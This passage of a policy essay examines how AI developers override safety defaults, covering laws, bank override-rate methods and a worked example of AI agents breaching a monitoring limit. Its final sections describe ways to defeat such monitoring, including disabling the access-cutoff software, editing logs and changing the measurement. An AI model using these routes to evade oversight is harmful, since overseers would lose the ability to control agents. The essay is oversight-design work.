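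The same month, METR, which also assesses OpenAI's models, found in a review that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. This may have been an honest mistake, since AI's effect on research speed is hard to measure and can change within months. But the chief executive and the officer base their decisions on the written justification in a risk report, so if it understates the danger, they have approved something riskier than they described.

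METR's finding shows that an informed outsider can catch an error of this kind, but it came about three months after the report. Anthropic's policy doesn't require anyone to reconsider an approval when a reviewer finds a serious mistake. The American nuclear regulator must end its permission early if later information doesn't support it. Anthropic could adopt a similar rule, under which an approval lapses 30 days after a reviewer finds a serious mistake, unless both approvers sign a corrected report.

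### Departures and changes under the law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, can make it illegal for a developer to depart from its own framework. It requires large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to publish a framework for catastrophic risk and follow it. It also bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they are following it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue.

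The law doesn't set limits on risk or require a developer to stop. It also doesn't penalise an override that the developer's framework allows, so a developer that promises less in its framework has fewer commitments it can violate. OpenAI's governance framework refers to the Preparedness Framework for who makes decisions. Under those rules, leaders may reject the advisory group's advice, so doing so isn't in itself a departure from the framework.

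A developer may also lawfully change its framework, but SB 53 requires it to publish any material change and its justification within 30 days. A company could loosen a rule, release a model a few days later, and explain both three weeks after that. Leaders who are determined to carry on therefore face less legal risk if they rewrite a rule than if they break it. OpenAI promises to meet the 30-day deadline and to present material changes to a board committee for oversight.

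The law covers smaller disasters than OpenAI's policy does. OpenAI's governance framework covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Under its Preparedness Framework, harm counts as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

New York legislators passed a stricter bill in June 2025. Their version of the RAISE Act would have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have been a default stop with no override. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. From January 2027, large developers must publish and follow a framework and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Penalties are up to $1 million for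 a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI contains the strongest default of the three. It is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. They promise to proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic (large-scale) risks to be acceptable. The companies make this judgement themselves, but if they find the risks unacceptable, they have to act, for example by adding safeguards and repeating the assessment, or by withholding or withdrawing the model.

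A signatory that changes its framework must record what it changed and why, and give the European Commission's AI Office the new version within five business days. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The Commission can also restrict or recall a model.

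None of the three laws requires a regulator to agree before a developer carries on. Regulators can read the developer's reasons, and in Europe they can impose a serious penalty if those reasons are bad.

### The case against stopping alone

Anthropic's main objection to a binding default stop is that a careful developer would lose ground to careless ones. OpenAI has moved towards a similar view and now proposes to slow frontier development through collective action among developers and government intervention. Siddiqui reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) that at a staff meeting in September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed a voluntary pause with rivals, although agreement may be difficult. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that the frontier companies had already signed a joint letter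 called Pacing the Frontier, and that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping.

The objection is much stronger against a long stop than a short one. Suppose, with invented figures, that a careful developer's models have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in the coming year and a careless rival's have a 3% chance. A two-week pause lets the careful developer improve its safeguards and halve its risk to 0.5%. The pause makes the world less safe only if it raises the rival's risk by more than half a percentage point, which probably wouldn't happen in two weeks. If the careful developer stopped for two years, it might lose its customers, its researchers and its influence on regulation. The rival's risk could then plausibly rise by a full point or more, which would cancel out everything the stop achieved.

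OpenAI's experience suggests that a developer can withstand a short pause. The August measures caused "great cost and delays", but by 11 September so many people were using Astra that OpenAI had to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. One case is weak evidence, and repeated pauses would be harder to withstand. Ten breaches a year, each with a two-week pause, would halt work for 20 weeks. A developer that expected this many breaches would need milder defaults for most of them.

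Another problem is that every developer can claim to be the most careful. If five companies each believe the world is safer with them in the lead, all five carry on, and at least four are wrong about being the most careful. Someone who doesn't work for the company making the argument therefore needs to judge it. Anthropic partly meets this need by requiring approval from its board and the Trust.

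Even if the argument is right in a particular case, it supports overriding a default in that case rather than having no default. A company could stop for two weeks and let its leaders restart sooner only if they named the rival, described the evidence that the rival's safeguards were worse, and explained how a delay would increase the total danger. OpenAI's clause on rivals already calls for most of this before the company lowers its own safeguards.

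The best answer to the objection would be a rule that stops rivals too. Anthropic itself recommends that third parties decide which developers must make a safety case and whether that case is good enough. If every developer had to satisfy the same third party, a company that stopped because its case was too weak could expect careless rivals to be stopped too.

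## Testing whether an override procedure holds

A third party that judged developers' safety cases would also have to judge whether their override rules work or only produce paperwork. It would need figures from practice as well as the written rules, because staff may not follow them. The Sydney children's hospital had a careful policy on independent double checks, but its nurses carried one out for about 1% of the doses that required it. Six measures cover most of what a third party would need to know.

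| Measure | How to calculate it | What can make it misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Breaches in which someone set the default aside, divided by all breaches | Unrecorded breaches, or a limit so loose that nothing breaches it |
| Refusal rate | Requests that the approver refused, divided by all requests | People drop weak requests before filing them |
| Share later judged justified | Overrides that a later reviewer accepts, divided by all those reviewed | The reviewer answers to the people who signed, or already knows how things turned out |
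| Renewal rate | Permissions that someone extended, divided by those that reached their end date | A new permission replaces the old one under another name |
| Time from breach to default | Hours from the first reading above the limit until the consequence begins | A typical figure hides one very slow case |
| Limits loosened near a breach | Changes that permit more, made when a breach is close, under way or recent | The company calls a change a clarification |

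The longest time from breach to default matters as much as the typical time. If a company suspends its agents within ten minutes after seven breaches but takes nine days after the eighth, its median is still ten minutes or less. The refusal rate is the most direct sign that an approver is willing to say no, but it leaves out requests that people drop after sounding out the approver, as nuclear operators can. The approver should therefore log informal requests too.

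### Why a low override rate proves little

Three hypothetical developers each report no overrides in a year. The first had eight breaches and suspended its agents every time. The second set its limit at 10%, and its readings never passed 6%, so it had nothing to override. The third had 20 breaches and let its agents continue after eight of them, a true override rate of 40%, but recorded only the 12 suspensions.

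The second company is easy to spot if it publishes its readings along with its limit. Bank examiners look for something similar. The FDIC's *Underwriting and Loan Approval Process* (2024), a chapter of a manual dated March 2007, lists both too many and very few exceptions to lending policy as possible warning signs. A lack of exceptions may mean the policy is too general to restrain anyone.

To catch the third company, an outsider has to recalculate the unmonitored share from the raw logs. If the outsider has time to check only 60 randomly chosen days of the year, the chance of finding at least one of the eight unrecorded breaches is about three in four, assuming they fell on different days. This works only if the company keeps its logs and can't edit them.

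### How banks track overrides of credit scores

Banks have counted overrides for decades because they base many lending decisions on statistical models. A model scores each applicant on how likely they are to repay, and the bank lends to those above a cut-off. In a low-side override, the bank approves someone below the cut-off, while in a high-side override it rejects someone above it. Continuing past a safety limit resembles a low-side override because both involve accepting a risk that the rule doesn't allow.

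A bank's override rate depends heavily on what it divides by. The OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), a bulletin from the regulator of American national banks, divided low-side overrides by the number of applicants below the cut-off. Suppose that 1,000 people apply, 200 score below the cut-off, and the bank approves 50 of those 200. The rate is then 25%, but it would be 5% if the bank divided by all 1,000 applicants. An AI developer could similarly make its rate look low by dividing by days instead of breaches. Four overrides in five breaches is a rate of 80%, while four overrides in 365 days is about 1%.

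The OCC also objected to leaving out borderline cases. Some banks sent applicants who scored between, for example, 190 and 210 to an analyst and didn't count the resulting approvals as overrides. The OCC recommended using 210 as the cut-off for counting overrides. By the same logic, a developer that created a "review zone" between 2% and 2.5% would still have to count each decision to continue within that zone as an override.

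The European Banking Authority's *Guidelines on PD Estimation, LGD Estimation and the Treatment of Defaulted Exposures* (2017) cover the models banks use to estimate how likely a borrower is to default and how much the bank would then lose. Under the guidelines, banks should record the size of each override, the reason, the date, and who made and approved it. They may raise the risk estimate as much as they like but should limit overrides that lower it. AI developers should copy this asymmetry, because a decision to stop should not require a second signature.

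The EBA also wants banks to offer a list of possible reasons wherever they can. A list makes overrides easy to count by reason. If a developer has staff explain overrides in their own words instead, a reviewer can later assign each override to a category and count them that way. The count might show that staff cited the same faulty log in six of the year's seven overrides.

Banks then mark the loans they made by overriding the model and compare how those loans perform with the rest. The FDIC tells examiners to check whether a bank drops or changes these marks in a way that spoils the comparison. The EBA also asks banks to compare the model's accuracy before and after overrides.

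Such a comparison can show that an override was in the right direction but went too far, a pattern described in a question submitted to the EBA. In an invented example, a model gives a group of borrowers a 4% chance of default, loan officers move them to a grade with a 1% chance, and 2.5% of them default. The officers were right that the model's estimate was too high, but they lowered it too much. An override at an AI developer could also be partly justified, for example if some log records did arrive late, but fewer than the head of engineering thought.

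AI developers can't judge overrides by their outcomes the way a bank can judge loans, because a bank makes thousands of loans and the bad ones show up within a couple of years. If continuing after a real breach causes visible harm only 2% of the time, a company that makes ten bad overrides still has an 82% chance of causing no visible harm. A later reviewer therefore has to check whether the stated facts were true and whether they justified the override.

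No official override rate separates healthy banks from unhealthy ones. The OCC told banks to set their own maximum, and the EBA wants a maximum for each model and action when a bank exceeds it. According to an undated answer on the trade site BankersOnline, OCC examiners reportedly looked for possible discrimination when overrides passed 10%, but the written procedures did not contain that figure.

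Regulators have disagreed less about what a high override rate means. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), from the same 2007 manual, describes a high volume of overrides as "equivalent to having no cut-off score", although it accepts that a temporary rise can be reasonable while a bank gets used to a new system. American guidance from 2011, which the FDIC (2024) reproduces, adds that a model probably needs revision if overrides are frequent or consistently improve the results. Likewise, an AI developer whose reviewers keep finding its overrides justified should repair the monitor or reconsider the limit.

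American regulators replaced the 2011 guidance in April 2026, and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew the 1997 bulletin the same day. The replacement, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, doesn't mention overrides, isn't enforceable, and leaves out generative and agentic AI. The OCC's list of withdrawn documents doesn't include the FDIC's credit card manual, so some of the older advice remains.

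### What eight breaches can show

A developer might have eight breaches in a year and override none of them. If its true override rate is *p*, the chance of this record is (1 − *p*)⁸. That chance is at least 5% for any *p* up to 1 − 0.05^(1/8), or 31%, so at 95% confidence the record is consistent with leaders who would override almost a third of breaches. If they had overridden one of the eight, the upper bound would be 47%.

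Eight breaches in a row without an override rule out the worst case, since leaders who override half of all breaches would produce such a record only once in 256 times. But it takes 29 such breaches to show that the override rate is below 10%, and 59 to show that it is below 5%. At eight breaches a year, reaching 29 would take more than three and a half years, and reaching 59 would take more than seven. By then, the company would probably have different models, leaders and limits.

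The calculation also assumes that every breach tempts leaders equally. Suppose seven of the eight came in quiet weeks and one came just before a major release. The company's record for breaches before a release is then zero out of one, and the upper bound is 95%. Outsiders care most about the weeks before a release but have the least evidence about them.

A maximum rate of the kind banks use doesn't work with so few cases, because a single override in eight breaches would exceed a 10% ceiling. It is more practical to set a count, such as requiring an outside investigation after three overrides in eight breaches. If the acceptable rate is 10%, this rule would trigger a needless investigation about 4% of the time when leaders override at that rate, and a warranted one 86% of the time when they override half of all breaches. Banks have a similar problem with borrowers who almost never default,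 and the BIS (2026), which hosts the Basel Committee, publishes separate guidance on checking models for such borrowers.

### Rehearsals and near-breaches

When real breaches are rare, a company has to create some of its own evidence. In a rehearsal, a tester feeds the monitoring system a false reading of 3.5% without warning the staff, and measures how long the agents keep their access. The tester can also send the safety officer requests that contain a planted flaw, such as a count of late records that doesn't match the files, much as researchers planted errors for nurses to find. If the officer refuses ten out of ten such requests, the officer would probably approve fewer than 26% of similar ones.

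A drill should actually cut off staff's access to the agents for a few hours, since a drill on paper won't show whether the manual process works. Even then, it tests the process better than it tests the leaders, because a chief executive loses only an afternoon to a drill but might lose a launch to a real suspension. People who suspect a drill will also follow the rules more carefully than usual. Unannounced drills in busy weeks reduce both problems, though no board is likely to allow one just before a release.

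Reviews of near-breaches also give evidence of how staff act under real pressure. The developer might exceed the 2% threshold on eight days a year but record between 1.6% and 2% on another 40. For each near-breach, a reviewer can check whether staff prepared for a suspension, whether anyone proposed changing the measurement, and whether the reading was correct.

A cluster of readings just under the 2% limit may also mean that someone is adjusting the figures, for example if 30 days fall between 1.8% and 2% and only two between 2% and 2.2%. Engineers may instead be slowing the agents down as the reading approaches 2%, in which case the logs should show fewer actions on those days.

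### One breach from start to finish

The running example can now go through a complete procedure. Every number in it is illustrative, including the 2% limit.

| Illustrative time | What happens | What goes on file |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 10:00 | The unmonitored share over the past 24 hours reaches 3.5%, and a one-hour clock starts | The reading, with an automatic copy to an outside reviewer |
| Tuesday, by 11:00 | Software withdraws the agents' access | The time when access ended |
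| Tuesday, 15:00 | The head of engineering files a one-page request | The claim that 3,500 records arrived late, and a promise to withdraw the request if fewer than 3,000 match |
| Wednesday, 12:00 | An engineer from another team checks the records | 3,460 match, so the true share was 1.77% |
| Wednesday, 13:00 | The safety officer, the named approver, records a first verdict, questions the head of engineering, and then decides | Both verdicts, with reasons |
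| Thursday, 13:00 | The board and the regulator have the full form | The time of delivery |
| Friday, 18:00 | The permission expires, and the agents lose access unless someone has approved a renewal | Any request to renew it, which was due by noon |
| Three weeks after expiry | A reviewer who signed nothing judges the override | A verdict based on what the signers knew on Wednesday |
| 30 days after expiry | The company publishes a summary | The limit, the reading, the kind of reason, the signers and the reviewer's verdict |

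In this version, the officer grants the request. The storage server that delayed the records is still slow, and the displayed share will stay above 2% until someone repairs the server. The permission allows a displayed share of up to 4%, as long as a daily check of the late records shows that the true share is below 2%. If the repair succeeds on Thursday and the displayed share drops to 1.8%, the override ends early.

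If only 2,400 records match, which leaves the true share at 2.3%, the head of engineering withdraws the request or the officer refuses it. Either way, the agents stay off until the reading has been below 2% for a full day, and the outcome is recorded.

The granted request adds one breach, one request, one override and no refusals to the company's figures. It counts as an override even though the alarm was false, because leaving it out would let the company decide for itself which breaches were real. Counting false alarms also shows when the log needs replacing.

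### Where a determined chief executive could still prevail

The procedure lets the chief executive overrule the officer openly. The chief executive can sign a written order at 14:00 on Wednesday, with the true share at 2.3% and the officer's refusal on file, and have the agents running again within minutes. The order expires on Friday at 18:00, like any other permission, and the board can cancel it sooner. But if the board doesn't meet until the following week, the order lasts long enough for the chief executive to complete the release. The file then holds the engineer's count, the officer's refusal, the order and its reasons, and the time when the board received them, which is enough for a director, regulator or court to establish who carried on and what they knew.

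The chief executive could also break the rules by telling an engineer on Tuesday morning to disable the software that withdraws access. The outside reviewer would still have the 10:00 reading, and a separate copy of the access log would show the agents working after 11:00. If the company holds the only copies and the same engineer can edit them, there may be no evidence left. Changing the measurement a month earlier would leave less evidence than disabling the software, unless the company keeps the raw data long enough for someone to recalculate the share.

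Pressure on the officer is harder to detect than either of these. If the chief executive persuades the officer to accept 2,400 records as close enough, the file shows an ordinary override with two signatures and a plausible reason. The officer's first verdict is the best clue, because the officer recorded it before talking to anyone. One change of mind proves little, since the head of engineering may have had a good answer. But an officer who first refuses in six cases and then approves all six is probably not exercising a veto, and the board can see this without knowing what anyone said in the meetings.
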